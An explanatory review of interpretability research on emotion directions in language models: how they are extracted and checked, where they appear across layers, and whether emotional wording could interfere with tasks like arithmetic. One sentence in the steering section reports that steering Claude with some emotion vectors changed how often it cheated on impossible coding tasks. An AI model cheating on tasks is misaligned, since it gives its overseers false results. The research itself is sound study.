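# Emotion directions in language models and their effect on unrelated tasks

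## Hidden states, emotion concepts and the question of interference

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states, which carry information about many properties of the text, including its emotional content. Researchers can often tell whether a passage is angry or cheerful by measuring how far a hidden state extends along a particular vector, called an emotion direction.

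Models naturally learn about emotion from human writing, since the next sentence of an angry letter depends on the letter being angry. It is much less clear whether emotion directions affect tasks where emotion is irrelevant. For example, a sum has the same answer whether the person asking is calm or furious. If the person's anger changes the model's hidden states, and that change disrupts the arithmetic, then emotional information interferes with the task.

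### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector, or list of numbers, for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta that several emotion studies use, has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states contains 4,096 numbers.

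Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block (usually called the "MLP" in the literature). The attention block contains attention heads, which work in parallel and copy information from one token's vector to another's. The feed-forward block then processes each token's vector separately. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the Golden Gate Bridge, where attention brings "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together at one token and the feed-forward block combines them into a representation of the landmark.

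Neither block overwrites the hidden state. Each adds its output to what is already there, so that for layer 12

h(12) = h(11) + a(12) + m(12)

where a(12) is the output of the attention block and m(12) that of the feed-forward block. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel: every layer takes its input from the stream through a linear operation and adds its result back through another. Information, once added, stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, and they saw hints that some components do remove it.

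This architecture makes interference possible. If the first line of a word problem contains the word "disgusting", attention heads can copy information about that word into the vectors of later tokens, where it can persist through many layers. Those vectors also hold whatever the model has computed about the quantities in the problem, because a transformer has no separate place to store tone.

After the last layer, the model normalizes the final hidden state and multiplies it by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula. The multiplication produces one score per token, and the model then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

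### What a direction measures

Each of those scores is a dot product, the result of multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the products. If one of the lists is a vector of length 1, the dot product measures how far the other list extends in that vector's direction.

A hidden state with only two numbers can illustrate steering and ablation. Let h = (2, 1), and let v = (0.6, 0.8) be a direction that represents anger. The dot product is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so h has an anger reading of 2. Adding three times v to h gives (3.8, 3.4) and raises the reading to 5. Researchers call this steering when they do it to a running model. Subtracting twice v from h gives (0.8, −0.6) and lowers the reading to 0. This is ablation, which removes the part of the state that lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged.

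A concept such as anger may lie along any direction in the residual stream, and there is no reason to expect a single one of the 4,096 entries to stand for it. Elhage and colleagues explain that one could rotate the whole space, and rotate every matrix that interacts with it to match, without changing the model's behaviour, so the individual axes have no special status.

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that concepts lie along lines. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) divide it into two claims in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models. The first is that the dot product of a hidden state with a concept's direction approximately measures how strongly the concept is present. The second is that adding or subtracting the direction changes the model's behaviour correspondingly. The standard illustration comes from early word vectors,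 which predate transformers. In these, "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as though the same step separated male from female in both pairs.

The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, that every concept a network uses lies along a direction, is almost certainly wrong. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) collect counterexamples in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, including the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak form holds only that some concepts lie along directions. There is plenty of evidence for it and a plausible reason to expect it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that networks consist largely of linear operations, which can handle a concept with little distortion if it lies along a direction.

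The weak form, that some concepts are represented linearly, is almost impossible to refute, because any concept that turns out to be nonlinear can be excluded from the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim of linearity to name the model, the layer, the concept and the dataset. Two of their cases show how much the choice of concept and dataset can affect the result. In the first, a small model learned from records of the board game Othello. Linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on hidden states, could tell black discs from white ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy. When the researchers changed the labels to "mine" and "yours", accuracy reached 99%. The model had encoded the board linearly, but by whose discs they were rather than by colour. In the second case, a well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of the items in one collection of analogies and fewer than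 30% in a larger collection. Likewise, a failed probe for "dominance" may reflect a poor choice of label, and an anger direction that works well on the texts it was derived from may do badly on others.

The direction that reads a concept out most cleanly can differ from the direction along which the model represents it, which matters for anyone who wants to both measure and steer with the same direction. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) gives an example with "cat" and "happy", whose vectors overlap. A plain dot product with the "happy" vector would therefore pick up some "cat" as well. A probe tilted away from "cat" avoids this and measures happiness perfectly, but it is no longer the vector that the model adds when a text is happy.

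### Categories and scales of emotion

To look for an emotion direction one needs texts with emotion labels, and psychologists offer two ways of labelling.

Discrete theories treat emotions as separate categories. Language-model researchers most often use Paul Ekman's list of basic emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. *Advances in Video Emotion Recognition* reports that some other lists have 27 or even 80 categories. It also notes that separate labels don't show which emotions are more closely related than others.

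Dimensional theories instead place emotions in a continuous space, usually with three scales. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, arousal from calm to excited, and dominance from submissive to in control. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) traces these scales to Charles Osgood and colleagues, who in the 1950s had people rate words between pairs of opposites and found that a few dimensions summarized much of the variation. *Dimensional Distribution Emotion State* (2026) gives contentment a valence of 0.75, an arousal of 0.22 and a dominance of 0.564, while sadness is negative on all three (−0.896, −0.424 and −0.672). Dominance is needed to separate emotions such as grief and rage, which, as *A-Situ* observes, have similar valence and arousal.

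Scores for individual words come from large rating exercises. For the NRC VAD lexicon, which covers 20,000 English words, annotators saw four words at a time and picked the ones that fitted a scale best and worst. The compilers converted these choices into scores. Researchers can use such a lexicon to check whether a direction in a model orders emotions the way people do.

The choice between categories and scales affects what an experiment can show. Anger, disgust and fear are all unpleasant, so directions for them may well share a component of negative valence. If steering toward disgust changed a model's answers to science questions, the cause might be either unpleasantness in general or something specific to disgust. An experiment that used only a disgust direction could not distinguish the two. The three scales also have limits, since nobody claims that they capture everything emotion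 words mean.

The "emotion" in an emotion direction is a concept that a text conveys, or the tone of its wording, so the term doesn't require a view on whether language models feel anything. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) uses similar language in describing earlier work on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which identified 171 directions corresponding to "emotion concepts". A text's tone can also differ from its content, as when a problem about dividing a dead man's estate is worded neutrally. Research on interference mostly concerns the opposite case, where the facts are neutral and the tone is not, such as an angrily worded problem about apples.

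### From encoding to interference

The question of interference comes from *TEMPER* (Dokme, Reichman and Heck, 2026), a benchmark of school-level problems in emotional and neutral wording. Its opening example is a student who insults a teacher at some length and asks what final exam score would bring the overall grade to 70. Dokme and colleagues give two reasons to suspect that the insults might affect a model's answer. The first is that models are known to be fragile under superficial changes to a prompt, such as its formatting. The second is that Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, had found emotional information in hidden states across a model's layers, which the *TEMPER* introduction describes as "suggesting [emotional signals] could interfere with downstream tasks".

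That sentence is there to motivate an experiment, and as motivation it is reasonable. As an argument it is very compressed. To get from "the model encodes emotion" to "emotion interferes with arithmetic", one needs four premises:

1. The model encodes emotion linearly in its hidden states.
2. The model's later computation uses that information.
3. Emotional wording moves hidden states along the emotion directions while the model is working on an unrelated task.
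4. This movement changes the task computation, and is not merely present alongside an error.

Someone could accept any one of these and reject the next.

The second premise does not follow from the first, because a probe can detect information in a hidden state that nothing downstream depends on. Barez and colleagues give "leftover" information from earlier processing as one example, and add that a probe may also pick up something that merely correlates with its label. Lee and colleagues call the formation of a representation and its use "logically distinct" claims. To establish use, they require an intervention that changes the representation and tests whether the output changes as the claim predicts. van der Ben and colleagues, for example, recovered a valence axis in two open models but left it to future steering experiments to test whether the models use it. Interventions can also miss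 information that a model uses. If ablating a direction changes nothing, the model may still hold the same information somewhere else.

Researchers would most naturally show that a model uses its emotion directions by testing it on a task where emotion matters, such as naming what a character feels or continuing a story in the same mood. That result wouldn't show what happens when the model reads an angrily worded problem about train times. The angry version will produce different hidden states from the calm one because it has different words in it. But it may also be longer, more colloquial and fuller of rare adjectives, and the states may have moved mostly in directions that track those properties. Dokme and colleagues report that emotional rewriting shifts final-layer states three to four times as far as neutral rewriting does. This measures the size of the shift, but the third premise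 is about its direction.

The widest gap in the argument is between the third and fourth premises, as the two-number example shows. Steering moved the state from (2, 1) to (3.8, 3.4), which greatly changed the anger reading. If the part of the model responsible for arithmetic takes its input along the direction (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to the anger direction, that input is 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1 before steering and 0.8 × 3.8 − 0.6 × 3.4 = 1 afterwards, so steering doesn't affect it. If that part takes its input along (1, 0) instead, the input rises from 2 to 3.8. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, but the effect of steering still depends on what later layers take from the hidden state, not only on how far the state moves.

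A correlation between wrong answers and large movements along an emotion direction would also not show that the movements cause the errors, because the rewording could cause both. An outburst in the middle of a problem might raise the anger reading and also put more words between two numbers that the model has to combine. If the extra words caused the error, removing the anger from the hidden states without changing the text would not fix it. Dokme and colleagues do not claim to have traced the mechanism, and they list localizing the interference to particular layers or attention heads as an open direction for research.

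## How an emotion direction is found and checked

The first premise in the argument for interference is that a model encodes emotion linearly. To test this, researchers run labelled texts through the model, record the hidden states at some layer and look for directions that separate the emotions. They usually average the hidden states over a text's tokens to get one vector per text. Researchers commonly use one of four methods to derive an emotion direction from these vectors, and the methods can produce different directions from the same texts.

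### Difference of means

The simplest method is to average the hidden states for each emotion and subtract. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, worked with eight emotions in two small Qwen models. Their direction for an emotion e is

v(e) = μ(e) − the average of μ(k) over the other emotions k

where μ(e) is the mean hidden state of the texts labelled e. Subtracting the average over all the emotions, including e, gives a slightly shorter vector that points the same way.

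Suppose that hidden states have only two numbers, and that there are two texts for each of three emotions:

| Emotion | First text | Second text | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | (10, 3) | (8, 5) | (9, 4) |
| Joy | (7, −2) | (9, 0) | (8, −1) |
| Sadness | (6, 1) | (8, −1) | (7, 0) |

The average of the three means is (8, 1). Subtracting it from each mean leaves (1, 3) for anger, (0, −2) for joy and (−1, −1) for sadness. A text's anger reading is the dot product of its hidden state with (1, 3), divided by the length of (1, 3), which is about 3.16. The first angry text's reading is (10 × 1 + 3 × 3) / 3.16 = 6.0.

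This direction has a flaw. Suppose the first number mostly tracks how formal a text is, and a page from a washing-machine manual has the hidden state (20, 0). Its anger reading is 20 / 3.16 = 6.3, which is higher than that of the angry text. The usual remedy is to collect neutral texts, find the directions along which their hidden states vary most (the principal components p₁, p₂ and so on), and remove those from the emotion vector:

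v′ = v − (v · p₁)p₁ − (v · p₂)p₂ − …

If neutral texts vary mostly along (1, 0), removing that direction from the anger vector leaves (0, 3). The manual then has an anger reading of 0, and the angry text has one of 3.

Removing the neutral components made a large difference in Khan and colleagues' models. They measured it with AUROC, the probability that a random text with the emotion gets a higher reading than a random text without it, where 0.5 is chance. Averaged over layers and emotions, AUROC rose from 0.616 to 0.883 in the smaller model and from 0.611 to 0.891 in the larger. At the layers they selected, a single component accounted for more than 99% of the variation among neutral texts, so these models were close to the two-number example.

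The choice of what to subtract also matters. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) subtracted the mean of neutral texts rather than the mean across emotions, then compared the resulting vectors by cosine similarity, which runs from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions. Opposite emotions such as happy and sad did not have a negative cosine similarity in any of the small models. Jeong's explanation is anisotropy, the tendency of hidden states to point in similar directions. In one model, the hidden states of unrelated factual sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.99.

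The choice of baseline probably also affects the cosines between emotion vectors. Vectors measured from the mean of all emotions add up to zero, so some pairs must have negative cosines. Vectors measured from a neutral baseline all share whatever separates emotional texts from neutral ones, which raises their cosines. A negative cosine between joy and sadness is therefore weaker evidence that the two are opposed when the vectors are measured from the mean of all emotions.

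### Singular vectors, probes and sparse features

Reichman and colleagues used singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the main directions of variation without using labels. They started from neutral sentences rewritten in several emotional tones, so that tone would be the main difference among the texts. The method stacks the texts' vectors as the rows of a matrix, subtracts the average row and factors the result:

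X = U Σ Vᵀ

The rows of Vᵀ are perpendicular directions in hidden-state space, ordered by how much of the variation each accounts for. The first few span an emotion subspace. For the six hidden states in the table, the first direction is about (0.23, 0.97) and accounts for 80% of the variation. The mean for anger lies at 3.1 along this direction, the mean for sadness at −1.2 and the mean for joy at −1.9.

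SVD therefore produces axes that order the emotions instead of one vector per emotion, and researchers have to interpret those axes. It also relies on tone being the largest difference among the texts. If the texts differed more in topic, the leading axes would describe topic.

A linear probe makes much heavier use of the labels. For a single emotion it has the form

p(anger) = σ(w · h + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the probabilities match the labels as well as possible, and w then serves as the direction. As with "cat" and "happy", this direction may differ from the one that the model itself adds.

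Sparse autoencoders take the most roundabout route. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild hidden states from a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, while using only a few of them at a time:

f = ReLU(W h + b)

h ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training penalizes both poor reconstruction and large values of f, so most f's are zero for any given token. Each direction, together with its f, is called a feature.

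Training a sparse autoencoder doesn't require emotion labels, so researchers have to search the dictionary for emotion features afterwards. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) ranks features by how much more often they are active in emotional speech than in matched neutral speech, and keeps the top six. Most features score near zero, but all six for anger reach the maximum score of 1, meaning they are active in the angry speech and inactive in the neutral speech. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026) selects emotion features in text models and compares them with ordinary emotion vectors. It suggests that intervening on the features may have fewer side effects because each represents roughly one thing.

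### The emotion vectors of Claude Sonnet 4.5

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic, identified the 171 directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers used difference of means on a much larger scale than most other groups.

The researchers began with 171 emotion words, from "happy" and "afraid" to "droopy" and "vindictive". For each word, Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence, which produced about 205,000 stories in total. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so Claude had to convey the emotion through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue and circumstances. In one angry story, the narrator shatters a coffee mug after a neighbour's untrimmed tree falls through the roof. All the emotions share the same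 topics, so the subject matter should largely cancel out in the subtraction.

The researchers then computed the vectors in three steps:

1. They averaged each story's hidden states from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
2. They averaged over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean across emotions.
3. They ran emotionless dialogues about things like code and geography through the model, took enough principal components to explain 50% of the variance, and removed these from the emotion vectors.

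They did this at every layer, but mostly report results from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The third step mattered less than in the small Qwen models. It smoothed some token-to-token fluctuations, but the main findings held without it.

Sofroniew and colleagues next checked the vectors on documents unrelated to the stories, drawn from large collections of web text and chat logs. The passages with the highest readings illustrated the right emotions. This is good evidence that a very high reading indicates the emotion, but it doesn't show how many emotional passages a vector misses.

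The researchers also multiplied each vector by the model's output matrix to see which tokens that vector would make more likely. The "sad" vector promotes "grief", "tears" and "lonely", and the "desperate" vector promotes "urgent" and "bankrupt".

For a third check, the researchers wrote 12 user messages that suggest an emotion without naming it. In one, the user's dog died that morning, and in another, someone is breaking into the user's apartment and the phone is almost dead. The researchers took readings at the colon after "Assistant", just before Claude's reply, and the vector for the suggested emotion generally had a noticeably high reading. The "loving" vector was active for all 12 messages, probably because Claude was about to answer kindly. Readings at this token therefore mix the user's emotion with the tone of the coming reply. Some of the messages also express the emotion too directly.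 The one for guilt ends with "I feel terrible", and the one for anger with "I want to scream".

The most convincing check varies only the dose in the sentence "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", from safe to dangerous. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that as the dose rises, the reading for "afraid" goes up and the reading for "calm" goes down. Emotional vocabulary can't explain the change, because the rest of the sentence stays the same.

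A vector whose activation rose with any larger number would also pass this test, so these templates are most informative when some of them become less alarming as the number grows. They also can't show whether the vector represents fear or danger, since nobody in the message is afraid.

### Steering as a check

All of these checks read the vectors without changing what the model computes. Steering does change it. At a chosen layer, researchers replace each hidden state h with

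h′ = h + s × ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

where ‖h‖ is the length, or norm, of h. Dividing v by its own length leaves only its direction, and the strength s sets the size of the push as a fraction of the hidden state's norm. If the hidden state has length 50, a strength of 0.05 adds a vector of length 2.5. A negative s pushes the other way.

Expressing strength as a fraction lets researchers compare layers and models whose hidden states have very different sizes. Papers define the fraction slightly differently. Khan and colleagues use each token's norm, with strengths from 0.01 to 0.05. Sofroniew and colleagues use the layer's average norm over a large dataset, and they chose a very large strength, 0.5, for the checks below.

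Researchers asked Claude "How does he feel?", started its answer with "He feels", and steered the model with an emotion vector on those tokens. Each of the 12 vectors tested made its own emotion word more likely and the others less likely. With the "angry" vector, Claude described clenched fists and bared teeth.

This test overlaps with the one on promoted tokens. Additions to the residual stream tend to persist, so a vector that favours the word "sad" at the output will usually also make the model write "sad" when the vector is added at an earlier layer. The mention of clenched fists is a little more informative, but Claude could have written it because it had already written "angry".

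A second steering test checked whether the vectors contained pieces of the stories, which might make Claude talk about fences and engagement rings. The researchers steered the model and asked "What just happened?" with no context. It still answered that it didn't know what the user was referring to. Steering with some of the vectors also changed Claude's choices, including how often it cheated on impossible coding tasks.

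### Vocabulary

A vector can pass many of these checks by tracking vocabulary alone. Stories about grief tend to mention funerals and empty chairs, whether or not they contain the word "grief". Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how well vocabulary alone could do by replacing hidden states with static word vectors, which assign each word one fixed vector regardless of context. Each story was represented by the average of its words' vectors, which ignores word order. The rest of the procedure followed the one used for Claude.

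The original stories were not public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions that a Qwen model had written from the same prompt. On topics held out from the extraction, the static vectors reached an average AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. They assigned 41 to 51% of stories to the right emotion out of 12, compared with 8% by chance. Even a direction made from the emotion words' own vectors, without any stories, had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.80.

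So banning the emotion word from the stories does not rule out a lexical explanation. Sofroniew and colleagues partly anticipated this. They expected a simple embedding model to arrange emotions by valence and arousal too, and treated that arrangement as a sanity check.

Using human writing does not solve the problem either. Barenholtz repeated the test on GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments with emotion labels, and got an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.82. Removing every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym lowered the AUROC only slightly, to between 0.78 and 0.81.

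Successful decoding can't settle whether language models rely on vocabulary alone, and Barenholtz accepts that the test doesn't cover the number templates or the steering results. Situations described without emotion words are weaker evidence than the number templates that models use more than vocabulary, because these descriptions still have a characteristic vocabulary. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) tested six models on clinical vignettes of this kind. Every model detected that a text was emotional, but identifying which emotion it conveyed depended on model size. A static-vector baseline on the same vignettes would show how much of either result requires more than word associations.

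If a direction tracked only vocabulary, an arithmetic problem written in angry words would still shift the model's hidden states along it. A changed answer would then not be enough to show that emotion had interfered with the arithmetic.

### Probe capacity

A trained probe can also succeed by learning the task itself, with little help from the way the hidden states are organized. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect this for probes that label individual words. They give each word a random label and keep it the same wherever the word occurs, so that "dog" might count as a verb in every sentence. There is no linguistic pattern to find, and the probe has to memorize the labels. A probe's selectivity, in the formula that Barez and colleagues also give, is

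selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

High selectivity suggests that a probe's accuracy comes from the hidden states rather than from the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective on part-of-speech tagging than small neural networks with similar accuracy, which is one reason to prefer linear probes.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether selectivity is a good measure. One probe in the paper scored 74% on the control task, only 20 points below its score on the real task. This made it the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper also questions the assumption that the representation can't contain random labels. Hidden states encode the identity of the word, and in a control task the word determines the label.

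It's also unclear how to apply control tasks to emotion, because the labels belong to whole texts and texts rarely repeat. One alternative is to give the same classifier readings on random directions. Khan and colleagues trained a classifier to sort tweets into positive and negative using only each tweet's readings on their eight emotion directions. In the smaller model, it was right 88.7% of the time with the emotion directions, 53.1% with random directions and 91.7% with the full hidden state. The classifier's capacity therefore can't explain the result, but vocabulary still could, since random directions carry much less information about words.

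Difference of means is less prone to this kind of error than a trained probe, because it has no weights to tune. Its main risk is that the texts under one label share something besides the emotion.

### Artefacts of the texts

Language models write most of the texts used in this research, and their writing has recurring habits. If Claude's nervous characters always wipe their palms on their jeans, a "nervous" vector may partly encode that detail. Testing the vector on more of Claude's stories would not expose the problem, because those stories would share the habit.

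Sofroniew and colleagues trained a probe to test whether Claude keeps track of a speaker's emotion even when the speaker isn't showing it. The training data were model-written dialogues covering 15 emotions. On held-out dialogues, the probe was right 39 to 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages with the highest readings had little discernible emotional content. They suspected that the probe had learned quirks of its training data.

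The results can also depend on which model writes the stories. Van der Ben and colleagues had two small models, Apertus and Gemma, each write a set of stories, then extracted vectors from both models using both sets. In every case, the main axis of the vectors correlated with human valence ratings at 0.72 to 0.83 at the best layer. For arousal, the best correlations were 0.41 and 0.45 with Gemma's stories, but at most 0.21 with Apertus's. A researcher with only the Apertus stories might have concluded that neither model represents arousal clearly.

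The vectors also depend on how the texts are used. Jeong compared vectors from models writing stories with vectors from models reading prepared passages, and writing separated the emotions better in all seven comparisons. However, the writing condition used ten stories per emotion and a token halfway through, while the reading condition used three passages and the last token, so writing itself may not explain the advantage. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) warns that differences between extraction tools can also be mistaken for differences between models. With the procedure held constant, it found similar arrangements of 21 emotions in five model architectures, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.92.

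The best way to address the worry about artificial texts is to use human-written ones. Khan and colleagues extracted their directions from GoEmotions, a human-written dataset, and used another, EmpatheticDialogues, to help choose the layer. Reichman and colleagues extracted theirs from artificial rewrites, then tested them on eight human-written datasets that included tweets, news headlines, Hindi short stories and German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Each emotion's average position in the human texts had a cosine similarity of 0.83 to 0.94 with its position in the rewrites, depending on the model and language group.

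That looks like strong agreement, but cosines need a baseline, because even unrelated sentences can have high cosine similarity in some models. Results on the same human texts were much weaker for probes restricted to the emotion subspace, with average accuracies of 39 to 47%. The emotional structure seems to carry over from artificial to human writing, but a reading on any single human text can easily be wrong.

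## How emotion is encoded across layers and tokens

The comparison between artificial rewrites and human writing comes from the study by Reichman and colleagues that *TEMPER* cites as a reason to suspect interference. The study covers five models: the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2, and Ministral 8B. A base model has only been trained to predict text, while an instruct model has been trained further to follow instructions.

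The researchers used the rewrites to find an emotion subspace in each model. A similar structure also appeared in the eight human-written datasets, in English and five other languages, so they concluded that the models have a "universal emotional subspace".

### What is universal

Part of the case for universality is that the emotions' average positions were similar in human texts and rewrites, with cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.94. Another part is that the emotions stayed in roughly the same order along the main axes from layer to layer. In the base Llama model, the average rank correlation between layers was 0.87 for the first axis, 0.83 for the second and 0.80 for the third, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. The order was also similar across models, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.86 between base Llama and the other four.

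Some of the stability between layers probably arises because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so any order that the words themselves impose at the start tends to persist. Rank correlations also ignore distances, which are less well preserved. Reichman and colleagues divided distances between texts in the human datasets by the matching distances among the rewrites, so a ratio of 1 means no stretching. Base Llama averaged 0.97 on English texts, but base OLMo averaged 1.46. In the instruct version of OLMo, about half the layers were so distorted that the paper gives the share of such layers instead of a ratio. That model's average cosine similarity was still about 0.9, so average positions can line up even when the distances around them are badly distorted.

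To see what a poor match looks like, the researchers ran the same comparison on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, in the instruct version of Llama. The average ratio of 29 suggests a sharp contrast with emotional text, but several emotional datasets had no overall ratio to compare it with because 40 to 71% of their layers were highly distorted. On "stress", another measure of mismatch where lower is better, the maths problems scored 0.28, compared with 0.29 for the German plays and 0.36 for the news headlines. By this measure, arithmetic fits the emotion space about as well as some emotional writing does.

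The linear probes averaged only 39 to 47% accuracy on human texts, partly because of very low scores on EmoEvent, a set of English and Spanish tweets. The probes for four of the five models were right 11% of the time in both languages, the rate expected from guessing among nine emotions. The probes for the same four models scored 49 to 65% on another set of tweets, and those for base Llama scored 55% and 50% on EmoEvent's two languages. The low scores therefore seem more likely to come from mismatched labels than from four models failing to detect emotion in these tweets. Without EmoEvent, the probes for the four models would average 51 to 56%.

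"Universal" can then mean that models arrange emotions in a similar order across languages and kinds of writing, but not that they share a vector. Reichman and colleagues needed complex transformations to map one model's emotion space onto another's, so an anger direction from Llama would not work unchanged in OLMo. Even within one model, the shared structure describes averages rather than individual texts.

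### Where in the model emotion appears

Emotional information can disturb a calculation only if it appears before the last layer. Published estimates of where it appears range from the first layer to two-thirds of the way through the model, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in how researchers measure it.

Jeong measured the average cosine similarity among 20 emotion vectors at four depths in SmolLM2 1.7B, a small open model. A lower value means the vectors point in less similar directions. In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) trained probes to sort Reddit-style posts into six emotions and "neutral". The probes were small two-layer networks, so they could also pick up nonlinear patterns.

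| Depth | Mean cosine, SmolLM2 1.7B | Probe accuracy, Qwen3 4B | Probe accuracy, Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 14.3% | 14.4% |
| 25% | 0.960 | 63.6% | 73.6% |
| 50% | 0.357 | 72.1% | 77.6% |
| 75% | 0.407 | 79.8% | 77.0% |
| 100% | 0.930 | 78.8% | 76.7% |

The cosine similarities suggest that emotions are distinct only in the middle layers, while the probe accuracies suggest that they become distinguishable within the first quarter of the layers and remain so with little decline. These results come from different models, but the two measures could differ just as much on the same model. Suppose the vector for anger is (10, 1) and the vector for joy is (10, −1). Their cosine similarity is 99/101, or 0.98, yet the second number separates them perfectly. Jeong's neutral baseline leaves a shared component like the 10 in every vector, which raises their cosine similarity but need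 not lower a probe's accuracy.

Accuracy at 0% depth is no better than chance because Zhang and Zhong read only the last token of each prompt, which is the same formatting marker whatever the post says. Before the first layer, that token's vector can't contain any information about the post.

When vectors are averaged over all the tokens, some emotional structure is present even before the first layer. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the Claude extraction on Gemma 2 27B, a base model with 46 layers, using 205,200 new stories by Claude Sonnet 4.5. One baseline used only the words' starting vectors, before any layer had run. The main axis of the resulting emotion vectors already correlated at 0.48 with human valence ratings, compared with 0.72 at layer 31, and "afraid" and "scared" already had a cosine similarity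 of 0.96. Much of the emotional structure in early layers therefore comes from the words themselves, which is consistent with Barenholtz's tests with static vectors.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, reported emotion clusters as early as layer 0. They gave Llama 3.2 3B descriptions of 480 everyday events, each in six versions that told the model to respond with a different emotion, and recorded the hidden state at the last token. In the raw hidden states, clusters began to emerge only at layer 9 of 28. After the researchers subtracted each event's average across its six versions, a linear probe separated the emotions perfectly at layer 0.

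Layer 0 here means the first layer's output, so attention may already have copied part of the instruction into the last token. The six versions of an event differ only in that instruction, and the subtraction removes everything they share. The probe can therefore succeed by detecting which emotion word the instruction contained, even from a faint trace. The signal is real, but it is weak evidence that the model has worked out an emotion from a situation.

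Measuring when the arrangement of emotions settles gives later layers. Hollowell compared the pattern of cosines among the 171 vectors at each layer with the pattern at layer 31. The similarity was about 0.89 for the first 22 layers, rose sharply over the next five and reached 0.999 between layers 27 and 34. The vectors also became readable as words around the same layers. When Hollowell used each vector to score all 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary, the emotion's own word typically ranked around 23,700th at layer 22 and around 5,400th at layer 23.

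The layer two-thirds of the way through Gemma falls inside this stable stretch. Sofroniew and colleagues used that depth in Claude partly because of evidence that nearby layers represent the emotion relevant to what the model is about to write. A different layer may well be better for recognizing emotion in the input.

In two smaller models, van der Ben and colleagues found nearly opposite patterns. In Apertus 8B, the correlation between the main axis of the emotion vectors and valence was near zero for the first half of the model, then passed 0.60 at 63% depth. In Gemma 4 E4B, the correlation peaked before the middle and, with one set of stories, fell to near zero by layer 18 of 42. But the overall arrangement of Gemma's emotion vectors hardly changed over those layers, so valence was probably still present, though no longer the largest difference among the emotions.

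The directions also rotate from layer to layer. When Apertus processed its own stories, the valence directions of any two layers had a cosine similarity of at most 0.49. Some of this difference may be noise, since there were only nine stories per emotion. But emotions can keep the same order along an axis while the axis rotates, so the stable rankings that Reichman and colleagues found don't imply that one vector works throughout a model. When steering at several layers, it is better to use a separate vector for each, as Wang and colleagues did.

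A probe's accuracy at its best layer should also be compared with that of a classifier based on word counts. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports that a linear probe for ten emotions did best at layer 11, with similar results from layers 8 to 17. The probe classified 63.6% of new texts correctly, compared with 54.6% for a classifier that used only weighted word counts, so using hidden states improved accuracy by nine percentage points.

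In these models, emotion is readable by about two-thirds of the way through the layers, and usually much earlier. This leaves at least about a third of the layers in which emotion could affect a calculation. For interference, whether such layers remain matters more than exactly where readability peaks.

### Valence, arousal and the shape of the space

Valence is the best-supported axis, and evidence for it predates current language models. As Hollowell recounts, Hollis and Westbury found in 2016 that valence, but not arousal, was among the main axes of static word vectors. In 2017, Radford and colleagues found a single "sentiment neuron" in a network trained to predict the next byte of text. In 2023, Tigges and colleagues found that transformers represent sentiment along a linear direction in the residual stream and that this direction affects what the models do.

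The main axis of variation among Claude's vectors for 171 emotions correlates with human ratings of valence at 0.81, and the second axis correlates with ratings of arousal at 0.66. Hollowell found correlations of 0.72 and 0.67 in Gemma 2 27B. These axes are the directions in which the vectors differ most. They aren't fitted to the ratings, so the method doesn't guarantee the agreement.

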